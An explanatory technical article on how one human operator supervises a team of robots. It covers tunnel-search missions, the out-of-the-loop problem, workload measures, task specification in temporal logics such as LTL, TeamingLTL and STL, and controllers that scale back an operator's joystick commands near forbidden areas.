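# Human supervision of robot teams: specifying tasks, intervening during operation, and what the evidence shows

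## What an operator of a robot team does

In human supervision of a robot team, one person, the operator, directs several robots at once. The operator states what the team should achieve, and the robots plan their own routes and movements. The operator steps in when something goes wrong or when the operator has information the robots lack. This falls between remote driving, where a person steers a single machine, and full autonomy, where nobody gives orders after the start.

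Engineers call this supervisory control, and the idea comes from work on single machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed it as a way to operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms remotely. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, strictly defined it as a person setting the starting conditions for a computer, receiving information from it and adjusting it now and then, while the computer closes the control loop. Closing the loop means that the computer measures the result of its last action and corrects the next one without waiting for a person.

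They compare the operator to a manager with a staff. The manager gives general directions, and the staff turn these into detailed actions and then summarize the results. The more capable the staff, the less the manager has to be involved. One weakness of this arrangement is that a manager who reads only summaries depends on their quality. An operator who sees and acts only through a computer may be unable to tell whether the remote machine is reacting to its surroundings or following a list of moves regardless of them.

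Each robot in a team usually carries its own controller, and another computer sits between the operator and all the robots. That computer may do little more than draw a map, or it may help with planning. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022) describes Copilot, a planning assistant that a team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built to help one operator deploy and run several robots.

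### One mission, from start to finish

In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) used two all-terrain vehicles and one four-legged Spot, made by Boston Dynamics, to search a tunnel in most of their test missions. The missions copied the format of the Subterranean Challenge, a competition that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) concluded in 2021. The robots look for objects such as ropes, drills and mannequins that stand in for survivors, and a team scores only if it reports an object's position to within 5 metres. DARPA let only one person per team command the robots. According to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), this rule was meant to keep human intervention small, and it pushed teams to build more autonomy.

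The operator first specifies the task, which can be as simple as a launch command with a search area or as exact as a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time. The robots then plan, and the operator checks the plan. In a tunnel search, a robot usually shows its intended path on the map and drives it unless the operator objects. The operator must explicitly approve any object the robots appear to have found, and *CERBERUS* (2022) describes a screen for approving or discarding each one. Teams need this check because each may submit only a limited number of reports, and detectors sensitive enough to work in an unfamiliar tunnel also raise many false alarms.

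The operator then spends most of the hour monitoring the growing map, each robot's status and whatever images the radio link can carry. Occasionally the operator intervenes, which differs from taking over the mission because the robot gets control back afterwards. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023), an account of Team MARBLE's run in the 2021 final, describes one example. A robot had planned a path towards an unexplored section of the course that was built to resemble an urban underground. The plan was sound, but the operator preferred to have the tunnel searched, so he or she drove the robot by hand through the tunnel's first stretch and then let it explore on its own again.

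Sheridan and Hennessy divided the operator's work slightly differently, into planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. The operator makes small adjustments from moment to moment while monitoring, takes longer to move from an intervention to new instructions, and works lessons into the next plan only slowly. Sheridan later added diagnosis between monitoring and intervening, in a short statement in *Automation*. The extra step is useful with robots in a tunnel, because a robot that has stopped may be stuck and need help, or it may be waiting for a teammate to pass and should be left alone.

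### From teleoperation to full autonomy

How much the operator has to specify depends on the control mode. Robinson and colleagues describe four.

In teleoperation, the operator drives the robot's movements directly, which requires a live radio link and nearly all of one person's attention. With waypoints, the operator marks points on the map and the robot finds its own way between them. In directed autonomy, the robots explore for themselves, and the operator either assigns a task ("go to this junction") or marks an area as important. Marking an area can raise the priority of every path that crosses it, so the operator can prioritize everything beyond the mouth of a side passage by drawing a box over the mouth, even before anyone knows how far the passage goes. Australia's CSIRO Data61, the team that built this system, found directed autonomy the most effective mode in the competition.

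Full autonomy means that the operator gives no orders after launch. In the fully autonomous missions of Robinson and colleagues, only the robots' movement was autonomous. The operator still confirmed every detected object, and safety pilots followed the robots on foot.

Each robot has its own mode at any given moment, so the operator can drive the Spot over rubble while the two vehicles continue exploring. Fan-out is the number of robots that one operator can supervise effectively while dividing attention in this way.

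### Interventions, and who starts them

An intervention here is any operator action that changes what the robots would otherwise have done. Robots and fixed rules can make many of the same changes without the operator, which makes the job harder for anyone watching the map. The table lists the common changes, with examples from the tunnel.

| Change | Example in the tunnel | Who or what can start it |
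|---|---|---|
| Add a task | Go to a junction; drop a radio relay | The operator; robots also generate exploration tasks |
| Cancel or reprioritise a task | Leave a dead end; search one branch first | The operator |
| Reassign a robot | Send the Spot to the stairs | The operator, or the robots by bidding |
| Place a waypoint | Route a robot around loose rock | The operator |
| Teleoperate | Drive through a narrow gap | The operator, while the radio link holds |
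| Pause | Wait while another robot passes | A fixed rule, or the operator |
| Return towards base | Deliver finds and map data | A fixed rule |
| Emergency stop | Halt before a collision | A safety observer beside the robot |

When the operator adds a task without naming a robot, the robots bid for it by comparing how well placed and equipped each of them is, and the best-suited robot takes it. In the CSIRO system, any robot can also take over an exploration task that another left unfinished.

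Fixed rules can be specific. Team MARBLE's robots turned back towards radio range once they held three unreported finds, or after five minutes of exploring with even one unreported. An image that had not reached the base counted as an unreported find, so a robot could abandon a promising passage because of one image. When two robots met, the lower-priority one waited, since neither could replan fast enough around a moving teammate. An operator who forgets these rules can mistake this behavior for a malfunction.

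The emergency stop is separate from other kinds of intervention. In the trials by Robinson and colleagues, an observer walked behind each robot and could halt it before it damaged itself or a building or injured anyone. Safety figures from trials like these describe robots with an observer close by, which a real search of a collapsed tunnel would not have.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

Under supervisory control, the operator does little for long stretches and then must act well at short notice, which people are not good at. Someone who has been watching automation rather than controlling the process is slower to notice a failure and less able to take over. Researchers call this loss of performance the out-of-the-loop problem.

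*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of what automation leaves to the operator. It discusses chemical plants and aircraft cockpits, but its argument is general. Designers automate what they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, including the abnormal cases that nobody knew how to automate. Automation also erodes the three things the operator needs to handle those cases. Manual skill fades without use, especially fine timing, so a formerly expert operator may overcorrect like a beginner. Knowledge of how the process behaves becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. And an operator who has not been controlling the process lacks a current picture of its state. Bainbridge mentions plant operators who came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build up that picture, but an emergency does not allow that much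 time. Something has usually gone wrong by the time anyone has to take over, so the situation demands more skill than ordinary operation.

Monitoring an automated system is hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. If a computer has the job because it decides faster and better than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as they are made. Bainbridge calls such checking "an impossible task". Her last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

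She also warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, and said that automatic systems should "fail obviously". Robots do not always do so. When one of Team MARBLE's robots slipped and fell in the cave section in 2021, it lost track of its own position, and a long winding corridor that did not exist appeared on the team's map. To an operator, an error like this can look like newly explored ground.

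Bainbridge's paper is a short argument that relies on other people's studies. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) cites more direct support from an experiment by Wickens and Kessel, in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic controller. Strauch, who had worked at the US National Transportation Safety Board, argues that later accidents kept illustrating the same problems. But manual control does not always help. Bainbridge reports a study by Ephrath and Young in which manual control did better on a single simple loop, while the autopilot did better in a busy cockpit simulator. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to the habit of treating human variability as a defect to engineer away, on the grounds that this variability is what lets procedures and automation work at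 all. Bainbridge had made a similar point when she called it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

The argument applies only in part to robot teams. The operator of a tunnel search is seldom bored, because detections and false alarms keep arriving. Operators are more likely to lose track of the robots because they are distracted. While the operator is deciding whether a blurred shape is a backpack, nobody is following the second robot. Loss of skill does look like a problem, though. In four cave runs of an hour each that Robinson and colleagues analysed, teleoperation took 8.65 minutes in total, or about two minutes an hour. Someone who learned to drive the robots only on missions like those would have had very little practice by the time they needed the skill. Each of the two operators in the later experiment had done roughly a hundred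 runs, so that experiment could not have exposed the problem.

### Measuring awareness and workload

Situation awareness is the operator's understanding of what the robots are doing, why, and what will happen next. In the best-known method for measuring it, developed by the engineer Mica Endsley, the experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions such as "Which robot is nearest the exit?" or "Which one will run out of battery first?" The score is the share of answers that match the simulator's record. Field researchers can't freeze real robots in the middle of a task, so they rely on interviews and response times, which are weaker evidence. A slow response may mean that the operator missed something, or that he or she saw it but gave priority to something else.

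Workload is how much of the operator's capacity the job takes up. The standard questionnaire, NASA-TLX, asks for a rating from 0 to 100 on six scales after the task: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the full version the operator also goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks, from each pair, the one that contributed more to the workload. The overall score is

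$$W = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the rating on scale $i$ and $w_i$ is the number of times the operator picked that scale. Many researchers skip the pairs and take a plain average.

Robinson and colleagues used NASA-TLX to compare workload in missions where the operator could command the robots and missions where he could only confirm finds. Both operators rated mental demand, time pressure and effort higher in the commanded missions. They also rated physical demand higher, which is odd for a person at a desk and suggests that the scales are not independent. Each operator ran the commanded mission first, so some of the difference may be due to the novelty of the course. A single rating after half an hour also cannot show whether the load was steady or concentrated in a short period, a difference that often matters for an operator of several robots.

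### What each kind of evidence can show

Claims about human supervision of robot teams rest on very different kinds of support, and much of the disagreement about supervision comes from mistaking one kind for another.

A mathematical proof can establish that a robot team will never enter a forbidden area, whatever the operator commands. The guarantee holds only while the assumptions of the proof's model are true. If the model assumes that each robot knows its own position, the guarantee no longer applies once a robot falls over and loses track of where it is.

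Laboratory studies can isolate a cause because the experimenter gives every participant the same tunnel and the same failure at minute ten, and varies only the interface. But the setting is artificial. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that an emergency is no longer rare once an experimenter schedules it, which may change how people behave, and that participants may not take a game seriously.

Field trials include difficulties such as loose ground and failing radios, but they are expensive and therefore usually small. The controlled experiment by Robinson and colleagues consisted of twelve half-hour missions with two expert operators. Although this required a lot of fieldwork, two people are a very small sample from which to generalise about operators.

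Operating records, the logs and incident reports of robots in service, are where to look for failures too rare to appear in any trial. They have no control group, because nobody repeats the same day's work without the operator. They also take a long time to interpret. Sheridan and Hennessy describe a study of nuclear plant failures in which investigators spent nearly 120 hours per event reconstructing what the operators had decided and why, and had only four major events to study.

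## Writing a team's task in temporal logic

A command such as "go to this junction" gives one robot one destination, but many missions also require robots to visit places in a certain order, follow a rule throughout, or patrol indefinitely. Temporal logic lets the operator state these requirements exactly, and software can then compute a plan from them. Robotics researchers use it more than any other notation for stating what a robot must do. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025), a survey of mathematical methods for specifying and checking robots, counted 90 papers that stated the required behavior in temporal logic and 21 that used a probabilistic version.

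### The operators of LTL

Linear temporal logic (LTL) starts from atomic propositions, which are statements that are either true or false at a given moment, such as "a robot is in room B". As the robots move, different propositions become true, and the resulting sequence is called a word. A formula defines which words are acceptable, and the robots can take any routes that produce an acceptable word.

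Formulas use the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (⇒), plus four operators for order in time.

| Formula | Read as | True if |
|---|---|---|
| $X\,p$ | next $p$ | $p$ is true at the next step |
| $F\,p$ | eventually $p$ | $p$ is true now or at some later step |
| $G\,p$ | always $p$ | $p$ is true now and at every later step |
| $p\;U\;q$ | $p$ until $q$ | $q$ is true at some step, now or later, and $p$ is true at every step before it |

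The definition of "until" requires the second statement to come true at some point, and the first may already be false when it does.

Operators can be nested. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) lists several patterns that recur in robot tasks. $G\,F\,p$ means that $p$ keeps coming true forever, which suits a patrol. $F\,G\,p$ means that $p$ becomes true at some point and stays true, as when a robot reaches its charger and remains there. $G(p \Rightarrow F\,q)$ means that every request $p$ eventually gets a response $q$. None of these formulas sets a deadline, so the last one is satisfied however late the response arrives.

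### A worked example with two robots

Suppose two robots must inspect room B before room C and never enter a closed corridor. The map has five places: a hall H where both robots start, the rooms B and C, an open passage D, and the closed corridor X. The hall connects to B and D, and D connects to C. The corridor X joins B and C. At each step a robot moves to a neighbouring place or stays where it is, and it inspects a room by being there.

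Let $b$, $c$ and $x$ mean that at least one robot is in B, C or X. An obvious first attempt at the formula is

$$G\,\neg x \;\wedge\; (\neg c \; U \; b) \;\wedge\; F\,c$$

or, in words, nobody is ever in the corridor, nobody is in C until somebody is in B, and somebody eventually reaches C. For a single robot this is correct. With two robots it has a hole, because "until" allows $c$ to become true at the very step when $b$ does. One robot could wait in the hall while the other moves to the passage, and then both could enter their rooms together. To require that B really comes first, the operator has to write

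$$\varphi \;=\; G\,\neg x \;\wedge\; \bigl(\neg c \; U \; (b \wedge \neg c)\bigr) \;\wedge\; F\,c .$$

Tumova and colleagues describe four steps from a formula to a plan. First, software translates the formula into a task automaton, a graph that records how much of the task is done. The automaton for $\varphi$ has four states:

- **Start.** Nobody has inspected B. If a robot enters B while C is empty, the automaton moves to *B done*. If a robot enters C or X, it moves to *Failed*. Otherwise it stays.
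- **B done.** If a robot enters C while X is empty, the automaton moves to *Both done*. If a robot enters X, it moves to *Failed*. Otherwise it stays.
- **Both done.** This is the accepting state. The automaton stays here unless a robot enters X, which leads to *Failed*.
- **Failed.** No move leads out.

The second step combines this graph with the map of robot moves. Two robots on five places have 25 joint positions, and pairing each with one of the four automaton states gives a product graph of 100 states. An edge joins two of these states only if the robots can physically make the move and the automaton changes state accordingly.

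In the third step, a computer searches the product graph for a path to an accepting state. From the hall each robot can stay, enter B or enter D, which makes nine joint moves to consider. Two moves turn out to be enough:

| Step | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | True propositions | Automaton state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H | H | none | Start |
| 1 | B | D | $b$ | B done |
| 2 | B | C | $b$, $c$ | Both done |

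The last step drops the automaton column and sends each robot its own column as a route. The formula does not assign rooms to robots, so the search determined both the assignment and the routes. A robot working alone would need four moves (B, back to the hall, D, C), or three if it broke the rule and went through the corridor.

The faulty first formula also allows a two-move plan in which both robots enter their rooms at once. Searching for the shortest plan would therefore not favor the one the operator wanted.

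### Missions that end and missions that do not

A formula is co-safe if any behavior that satisfies it is guaranteed to do so after a finite number of steps, whatever happens afterwards. The parts of $\varphi$ about the rooms are co-safe, since nothing the robots do later can undo an inspection. The ban on the corridor is a safety requirement, so a violation can be detected in finite time, but no finite run can prove that a robot will never enter. For missions with an end, many planners use LTL on finite traces (LTL$_f$), in which "always" means until the last step of the mission.

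An endless mission has no last step to inspect, so it needs a different test for success. Its task automaton is a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite run if the run passes through accepting states infinitely often. If any plan satisfies the formula, then so does one made of a finite prefix followed by a cycle that the robots repeat forever, which Tumova and colleagues call a lasso. A computer can therefore search for lassos instead of checking infinite plans one by one. If a complete search before launch finds no lasso, then no plan on that map satisfies the formula.

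Suppose the operator asks for an endless patrol of both rooms, $G\,F\,b \wedge G\,F\,c$. The plan in the table satisfies this formula if both robots then stay put, because B and C are both occupied at every later step. The plan's cycle then has length one. An operator who wanted the robots to keep moving would have to specify that, for instance by adding that each room must also be empty infinitely often.

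### How the number of states grows

The example was small enough to do by hand. Two robots on a map of ten cells have $10^2 = 100$ joint positions, but ten robots have $10^{10}$, or ten billion. Each joint position must be paired with every state of the automaton, so even the four-state automaton above brings the total to forty billion combinations.

The automaton can also grow exponentially with the length of the formula in the worst case, although Tumova and colleagues say that it is usually much smaller in practice. The formula has to be translated into an automaton before the planner considers any robot moves, and this can take a long time even when the automaton is small. Luo and Liu (2024), in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications*, cite a task of collecting five keys and then opening five doors. A laptop took about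 half an hour to translate that formula, and the resulting automaton had only 65 nodes and 792 edges. For one of their own tasks, the translation had not finished after an hour.

Some planners sample parts of the product graph, or repeatedly plan a short way ahead, instead of building the whole graph. These methods often have a weaker guarantee of finding a plan if one exists.

### Counting robots and nesting tasks

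Much of the growth comes from telling identical robots apart. If ten robots are interchangeable, only the number in each cell matters, and there are 92,378 ways to distribute them over ten cells, compared with ten billion if each robot is tracked separately. Counting LTL suits interchangeable robots because its formulas can require a minimum number of robots at a task. Capability temporal logic does something similar for mixed teams by specifying what the robots must be able to do. In *HECTOR*, a system for supervising large teams (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), each subtask has the form "at least $n$ robots perform action $a$ at location $s$", and LTL puts the tasks in order.

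Luo and Liu split one long formula into a tree of short ones. In one of their examples, robots must pick up and deliver item *a*, then items *b* and *c* in either order. Written as a single formula, this task gives an automaton with 17 states and 102 transitions. In the hierarchical version, three short formulas at the bottom each cover one delivery, and one formula at the top puts the deliveries in order. Together, their automata have 8 states and 18 transitions. With this structure and some search shortcuts, Luo and Liu planned for up to 30 robots in about three minutes. The plans were not optimal, but the single-formula versions of the same tasks produced no automaton within an hour.

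The hierarchy also changes what a formula means. Each robot works on at most one bottom-level formula at a time, and only the robots working on a formula affect whether it is satisfied. Luo and Liu use this to show that their language is more expressive, since two bottom-level formulas can contradict each other and still both be satisfied if different robots handle them. But if the operator writes "never enter the corridor" into the formula for one delivery, the ban doesn't bind a robot that is working on another delivery or on none. The ban can't go in the top-level formula either, because that formula may refer only to the formulas below it, so it would be safer to delete the corridor from the map.

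### Coordination rules on a Petri net

Some requirements concern how a team shares its work over weeks of operation, rather than where its robots should go. Lacerda and Lima, in *Petri Net Based Multi-Robot Task Coordination from Temporal Logic Specifications*, write such rules in LTL and enforce them on a Petri net, a diagram of "places" that hold tokens. One place might represent idle robots and another failed jobs waiting in a queue, with one token for each robot or job. Assigning a job moves a token from the idle place to the working place. Adding a robot only adds a token, so the diagram stays the same size.

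Their example is a team whose robots break down and can repair each other. Some robots turn out to be beyond repair, and a person has to replace them. The five rules include these three:

- If the working robots are at least as many as the jobs in the system, do not ask for a replacement, because that takes a person's time.
- If the number of broken and irreparable robots reaches a threshold, do not assign the remaining robots to any job, so that they are free for repairs.
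- If any failed job is waiting, do not start a new one.

Software translates the rules into an automaton and merges it with the net. The result is a program called a supervisor, which determines after every event which events to allow next. It can withhold a job assignment but cannot stop a robot from breaking down, so it can't enforce rules that require it to block breakdowns. Checking for this mistake takes a lot of computation. For a net with fewer than 50 reachable states, the check already involved more than 100,000 states. Lacerda and Lima therefore restrict how rules may be written so that the mistake can't occur.

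A net of only 35 places can represent 886,664 different situations for a team of eight robots with two types of job and up to eight jobs of each type. With six types of job, the supervisor has 77 places whether the team has 8 robots or 32. Lacerda and Lima computed these results and had not yet tried the method on real robots.

The rules can only forbid events, so a team that does nothing may comply with all of them. The three rules above can bring the team to a standstill. Suppose half of the robots are beyond repair, which is the threshold Lacerda and Lima used, the rest are in working order but idle, and there are fewer jobs than working robots. The second rule forbids assigning the jobs, although there is nothing left to repair, and the first forbids calling a person to replace the robots that are beyond repair. The team does nothing until jobs outnumber working robots. Lacerda and Lima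 leave guarantees of progress to later work.

### TeamingLTL

Standard LTL grew out of program verification, where the system is a single program whose whole state is visible. In a robot team, however, each robot senses only its own surroundings, and several robots may be able to do the same job. *Teaming Linear Temporal Logic* (Fawcett and Konidaris, Robotics: Science and Systems, 2026) extends LTL to handle both conditions.

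TeamingLTL gives each robot its own version of every proposition, tied to what that robot can sense or decide. For example, "senses a can" may be true for robot 3 and false for robot 4. The operator writes only the general version, which is true if at least one robot in the relevant group satisfies it. The operator cannot name a particular robot. An automated planner selects the robots later, so the same formula can be used for a team of two or eight.

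New operators then describe how the work divides among robots.

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $[\psi]$ | A separate group satisfies $\psi$ | One group stocks shelves while another collects orders |
| $c\,\psi$ | $c$ separate groups each satisfy $\psi$ | Three groups unload three deliveries |
| $A\,\varphi$ | One robot satisfies all of $\varphi$ by itself | The same robot fetches all three items |
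| $E\,\varphi$ | Every robot satisfies $\varphi$ | All robots follow the traffic rules |
| $\{\psi\}$ | A group satisfies $\psi$, if anyone is free to join it | Optional work |

Small changes in notation can change how many robots a task needs. The formula $[a] \wedge [b]$ needs two robots because groups at the same level cannot share members, while $[a] \wedge b$ may need only one. In the inspection example, an operator who wants one robot to see both rooms, perhaps so that the same camera takes all the pictures, can write $A\,F(b \wedge F\,c)$.

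Software converts a TeamingLTL formula into ordinary LTL so that existing tools can process it. It replaces each new operator with a longer expression that covers every robot, and adds propositions that record who belongs to which group. The human operator doesn't have to write this longer formula, but the computer still has to process it. With $N$ robots and operators nested $d$ deep, the number of terms grows roughly as $N^d$, a factor of about a thousand for ten robots and three levels.

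Fawcett and Konidaris first use the language to check an existing plan. A shop has six cashiers, each of whom takes a half-hour break during a four-hour shift, and at least four checkout lanes must stay open. The requirement is $G\,4w$, where $w$ means that a cashier is working. The cashiers' preferred break times fail the check because three cashiers want to leave at the two-hour mark. A revised schedule with no more than two away at once passes.

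In a second demonstration, on emergency dispatch, each major traffic accident requires a separate group of three police units, one ambulance and one fire crew until every unit in the system, dispatched or not, registers the accident as over. The designer has to set the maximum number of simultaneous accidents in advance, because each accident needs its own propositions.

In the third, robots collect cans from unknown locations for recycling, first in a simulated grid and then in a real building. Four rules, applied to every robot, cover the whole task: search if holding nothing and sensing no can, grab a can if sensing one, carry it to the recycling point, and drop it there. A computer turns the rules into a controller by treating the task as a game in which the environment sets the sensor readings and the controller responds with actions. A winning strategy is a controller that keeps the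 formula true whatever the environment does within the model. In another simulated run, two robots had to collect cans and two others had to collect boxes, and the formula did not specify which robots took which job.

On real robots, going from one robot to several required changing only the team size, not the formula. Fawcett and Konidaris could compute controllers for up to eight robots before the computing took too long. That limit is surprising for this task because each robot follows the same four rules using only its own sensors, so eight copies of the one-robot controller would satisfy the formula just as well. The computing takes so long because it produces one controller for the whole team, which is only worthwhile if the robots have to coordinate.

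The treatment of partial observability is also narrower than the term suggests. The formula accounts for each robot sensing only its own cell, but the simulated team has a central controller that receives every robot's sensor reports at every step. In a tunnel where robots drop out of radio range for minutes at a time, the controller would not receive those reports.

### Signal temporal logic and its score

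LTL treats a robot that passes one centimetre from a person the same as one that passes ten metres away, provided neither touches anyone. Signal temporal logic (STL) instead works with measured quantities and clock time. Its basic statements compare a measurement with a threshold, and its temporal operators include a time interval. $G_{[0,30]}$ means "at all times in the next 30 seconds", and $F_{[0,30]}$ means "at some time in the next 30 seconds".

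Every STL formula also has a robustness score, usually written $\rho$, which is positive if the behavior satisfies the formula and negative if the behavior violates it. For a basic statement, the score is the margin by which the measurement clears the threshold. "Always" takes the smallest score over the interval, "eventually" takes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of its two parts' scores.

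Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from a person and come within 2 metres of a doorway at some point in the first 30 seconds:

$$G_{[0,30]}(d_{\text{person}} - 1 \ge 0)\;\wedge\;F_{[0,30]}(2 - d_{\text{door}} \ge 0)$$

| Time (s) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to person (m) | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Margin over 1 m | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Distance to doorway (m) | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
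| Margin under 2 m | −4.0 | −2.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The first part scores 0.4, the smallest value in its row, and the second scores 0.5, the largest in its row. The whole formula scores the smaller of these, 0.4. The behavior would still satisfy the formula even if every distance were off by a little less than 40 centimetres. If the robot had come as close as 0.7 metres to the person, the score would have been −0.3.

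A planner can search for the behavior with the highest score, which tends to leave room for error. But the score depends entirely on the worst moment, so a robot that came too close once gets the same score as one that stayed that close for the full 30 seconds. The score also compares margins in different units directly, so if one requirement is in metres and another in percent of battery charge, the smaller number sets the score. The four readings in the table don't cover the seconds in between.

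The score is hard to maximize because it is built from minima and maxima, which standard optimization methods handle badly. One solution adds a yes-or-no variable for each time at which an event might happen, but larger formulas and finer time steps require more of these variables. For large mixed teams, a laboratory at Worcester Polytechnic Institute uses only a part of STL, chosen because it scales well, and reports having used it on large teams of real robots.

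### What "correct by construction" covers

Engineers call a plan or controller correct by construction if the method that produced it guarantees that it satisfies the formula. This guarantee depends on the model's assumptions. In GR(1), a widely used fragment of LTL, the formula includes these assumptions and has the form "assumptions imply goals". An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so if the surroundings permanently break an assumption, the robots satisfy the specification whatever they do.

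The first assumption is that the map is correct. If rubble blocks the passage D in the inspection example, robot 2 never reaches C, and the proof that it would is useless. It is more dangerous if the map shows the closed corridor a few metres from its real position, because a robot can then drive into it while every record shows that it kept the rule. After a robot fell, a corridor appeared on Team MARBLE's map that a planner would have treated as another legal route.

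The propositions depend on sensors. The automaton moves to *B done* when a robot reports that it is in B, even if the robot's position estimate is wrong and it is still in the hall. The automaton never moves back, so robot 2 enters C too early.

Another assumption is that each action succeeds. Fawcett and Konidaris leave movement and grasping to low-level controllers on each robot. In their grid model, a robot that grabs a can is holding it at the next step and keeps holding it until it executes a drop action. The model doesn't allow for a can slipping out of the gripper. The inspection plan also assumes that both robots take each step together, but a real robot may need a minute to reach B while its partner gets to the passage in ten seconds. The partner then has to wait for a message, so visiting the rooms in the planned order depends on the radio.

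Tumova and colleagues acknowledge that perfect models do not exist in practice. Some methods therefore model uncertain outcomes explicitly, for instance by assigning them probabilities, but the designer then has to get those probabilities right too. Wang and colleagues argue that no general measure reliably predicts whether a plan will stay sound once the robots start to carry it out, so they want a person to validate it.

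The formula may also fail to express what the operator meant, and no proof can reveal this. In an example from Tumova and colleagues' tutorial, a robot is supposed to patrol an office and avoid an epoxy floor, which should be written as $G\,\neg\mathit{epoxy}$. The printed formula has $\neg G\,\mathit{epoxy}$, which only rules out a robot that spends all its time on the epoxy. A planner that followed it could send the robot across the floor, and the plan would still be correct by construction. An operator who looked at the route on a map before approving it would have a good chance of catching the mistake.

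## Letting a person change or override a running plan

If a plan starts to look wrong while the robots are running, the operator can steer one robot off its route with a joystick, or change the task and let the robots replan. Either action can undo the guarantee that came with the original plan. Researchers have therefore built controllers and planners that accept an operator's changes only within limits, which usually come from the same map and formula as the plan.

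### Adding the operator's command to the robot's own

A mixed-initiative controller adds two commands together:

$$u = u_r + \kappa\,u_h$$

Here $u_r$ is the velocity the robot's controller has chosen, $u_h$ is the velocity the operator asks for with the joystick, and the gain $\kappa$ is between 0 and 1. Loizou and Kumar proposed the idea in 2007 to keep a person from steering a robot into fixed obstacles. *Human-in-the-Loop Mixed-Initiative Control under Temporal Tasks* (Guo, Andersson and Dimarogonas, 2018) extended it to a robot with a task in LTL. In that paper, the gain falls to zero near any state from which the robot could no longer complete the hard part of its task.

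A state here combines the robot's location with its progress through the task automaton. A state is forbidden if every path from it to an accepting state breaks a hard constraint. A computer checks this by searching for a path from each state the robot could reach. A closed corridor stays forbidden throughout a mission, but the rest of the forbidden area can change as the robot makes progress. For example, if a single robot has to inspect room B before room C, then C is forbidden until the robot has been to B. After that, the operator can drive it into C.

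The gain depends on the distance $d$ to the nearest forbidden region:

$$\kappa = \frac{\rho(d-d_s)}{\rho(d-d_s)+\rho(\varepsilon+d_s-d)}, \qquad \rho(s)=\begin{cases} e^{-1/s} & \text{if } s>0\\ 0 & \text{if } s\le 0\end{cases}$$

The designer chooses the safety distance $d_s$ and the width $\varepsilon$ of a buffer beyond it. The gain is exactly 0 at the safety distance or closer, and exactly 1 beyond the buffer.

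Suppose $d_s$ is 0.5 metres and $\varepsilon$ is 1 metre. The operator pushes a robot towards the closed corridor at 0.5 metres per second, while the robot's own controller steers away at 0.2 metres per second.

| Distance to corridor | $\rho(d-d_s)$ | $\rho(\varepsilon+d_s-d)$ | Gain | Speed towards corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 m | 0.264 | 0.018 | 0.935 | 0.27 m/s |
| 0.75 m | 0.018 | 0.264 | 0.065 | −0.17 m/s |
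| 0.50 m | 0 | 0.368 | 0 | −0.20 m/s |

The operator has almost full control at 1.25 metres, but at 0.75 metres the robot backs away however long the operator holds the stick forward. The two commands cancel at about 0.95 metres, so the robot stops there, nearly half a metre short of the safety distance.

A narrow buffer makes this much more abrupt. If $\varepsilon$ is only 20 centimetres, the gain goes from about 0.000002 to 0.999998 over the middle 10 centimetres, and the robot would seem to stop responding all at once. The gain also scales joystick commands in every direction, so when the robot is close to the corridor, the operator can't steer it away either and has to rely on the robot's own controller.

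The safety proof depends on that controller. Where the gain is zero, only $u_r$ moves the robot, and Guo and colleagues assume that $u_r$ points straight away from the forbidden region at its boundary, so no joystick command can push the robot in. The proof also assumes that a robot can change velocity instantly. A real robot needs some distance to brake, and the designer must allow for that distance when choosing $d_s$.

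Guo and colleagues tested the controller in a simulated office measuring 100 by 45 metres. For 100 seconds, the operator drove a wheeled robot towards a room that the hard constraints ruled out. The gain on the operator's input approached zero, and the robot continued its plan.

### Several robots, and commands with deadlines

Yu, Fedeli and Dimarogonas (2023), in *Reactive and human-in-the-loop planning and control of multi-robot systems*, gave each robot in a team its own formula and its own mixed-initiative controller. The gain now has to account for obstacles as well as for "trap states", from which a robot can't complete its task. Yu and colleagues compute one gain for each and take a weighted average:

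$$\kappa = G\,\kappa_{\text{obstacle}} + (1-G)\,\kappa_{\text{trap}}$$

Averaging the two gains gives weaker protection than using either one alone. Suppose the weight $G$ is one half, and the robot is at the safety distance from an obstacle but far from any trap state. Then $\kappa_{\text{obstacle}}$ is 0, $\kappa_{\text{trap}}$ is 1, and half of the operator's command still gets through. The robot's own controller has to overcome that half to prevent a collision. Multiplying the gains would avoid the problem, because the product is zero whenever either gain is zero. The printed formula also appears to swap two distances in one place, which is easy to correct.

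In Yu and colleagues' demonstration, three wheeled robots patrolled a 5 by 6 metre floor at up to 0.35 metres per second. After a minute, a person began walking among the robots while steering one with a joystick. The person at times tried to drive it into themselves, but the robot did not follow those commands. Yu and colleagues report no measurements of the person's workload, errors or awareness.

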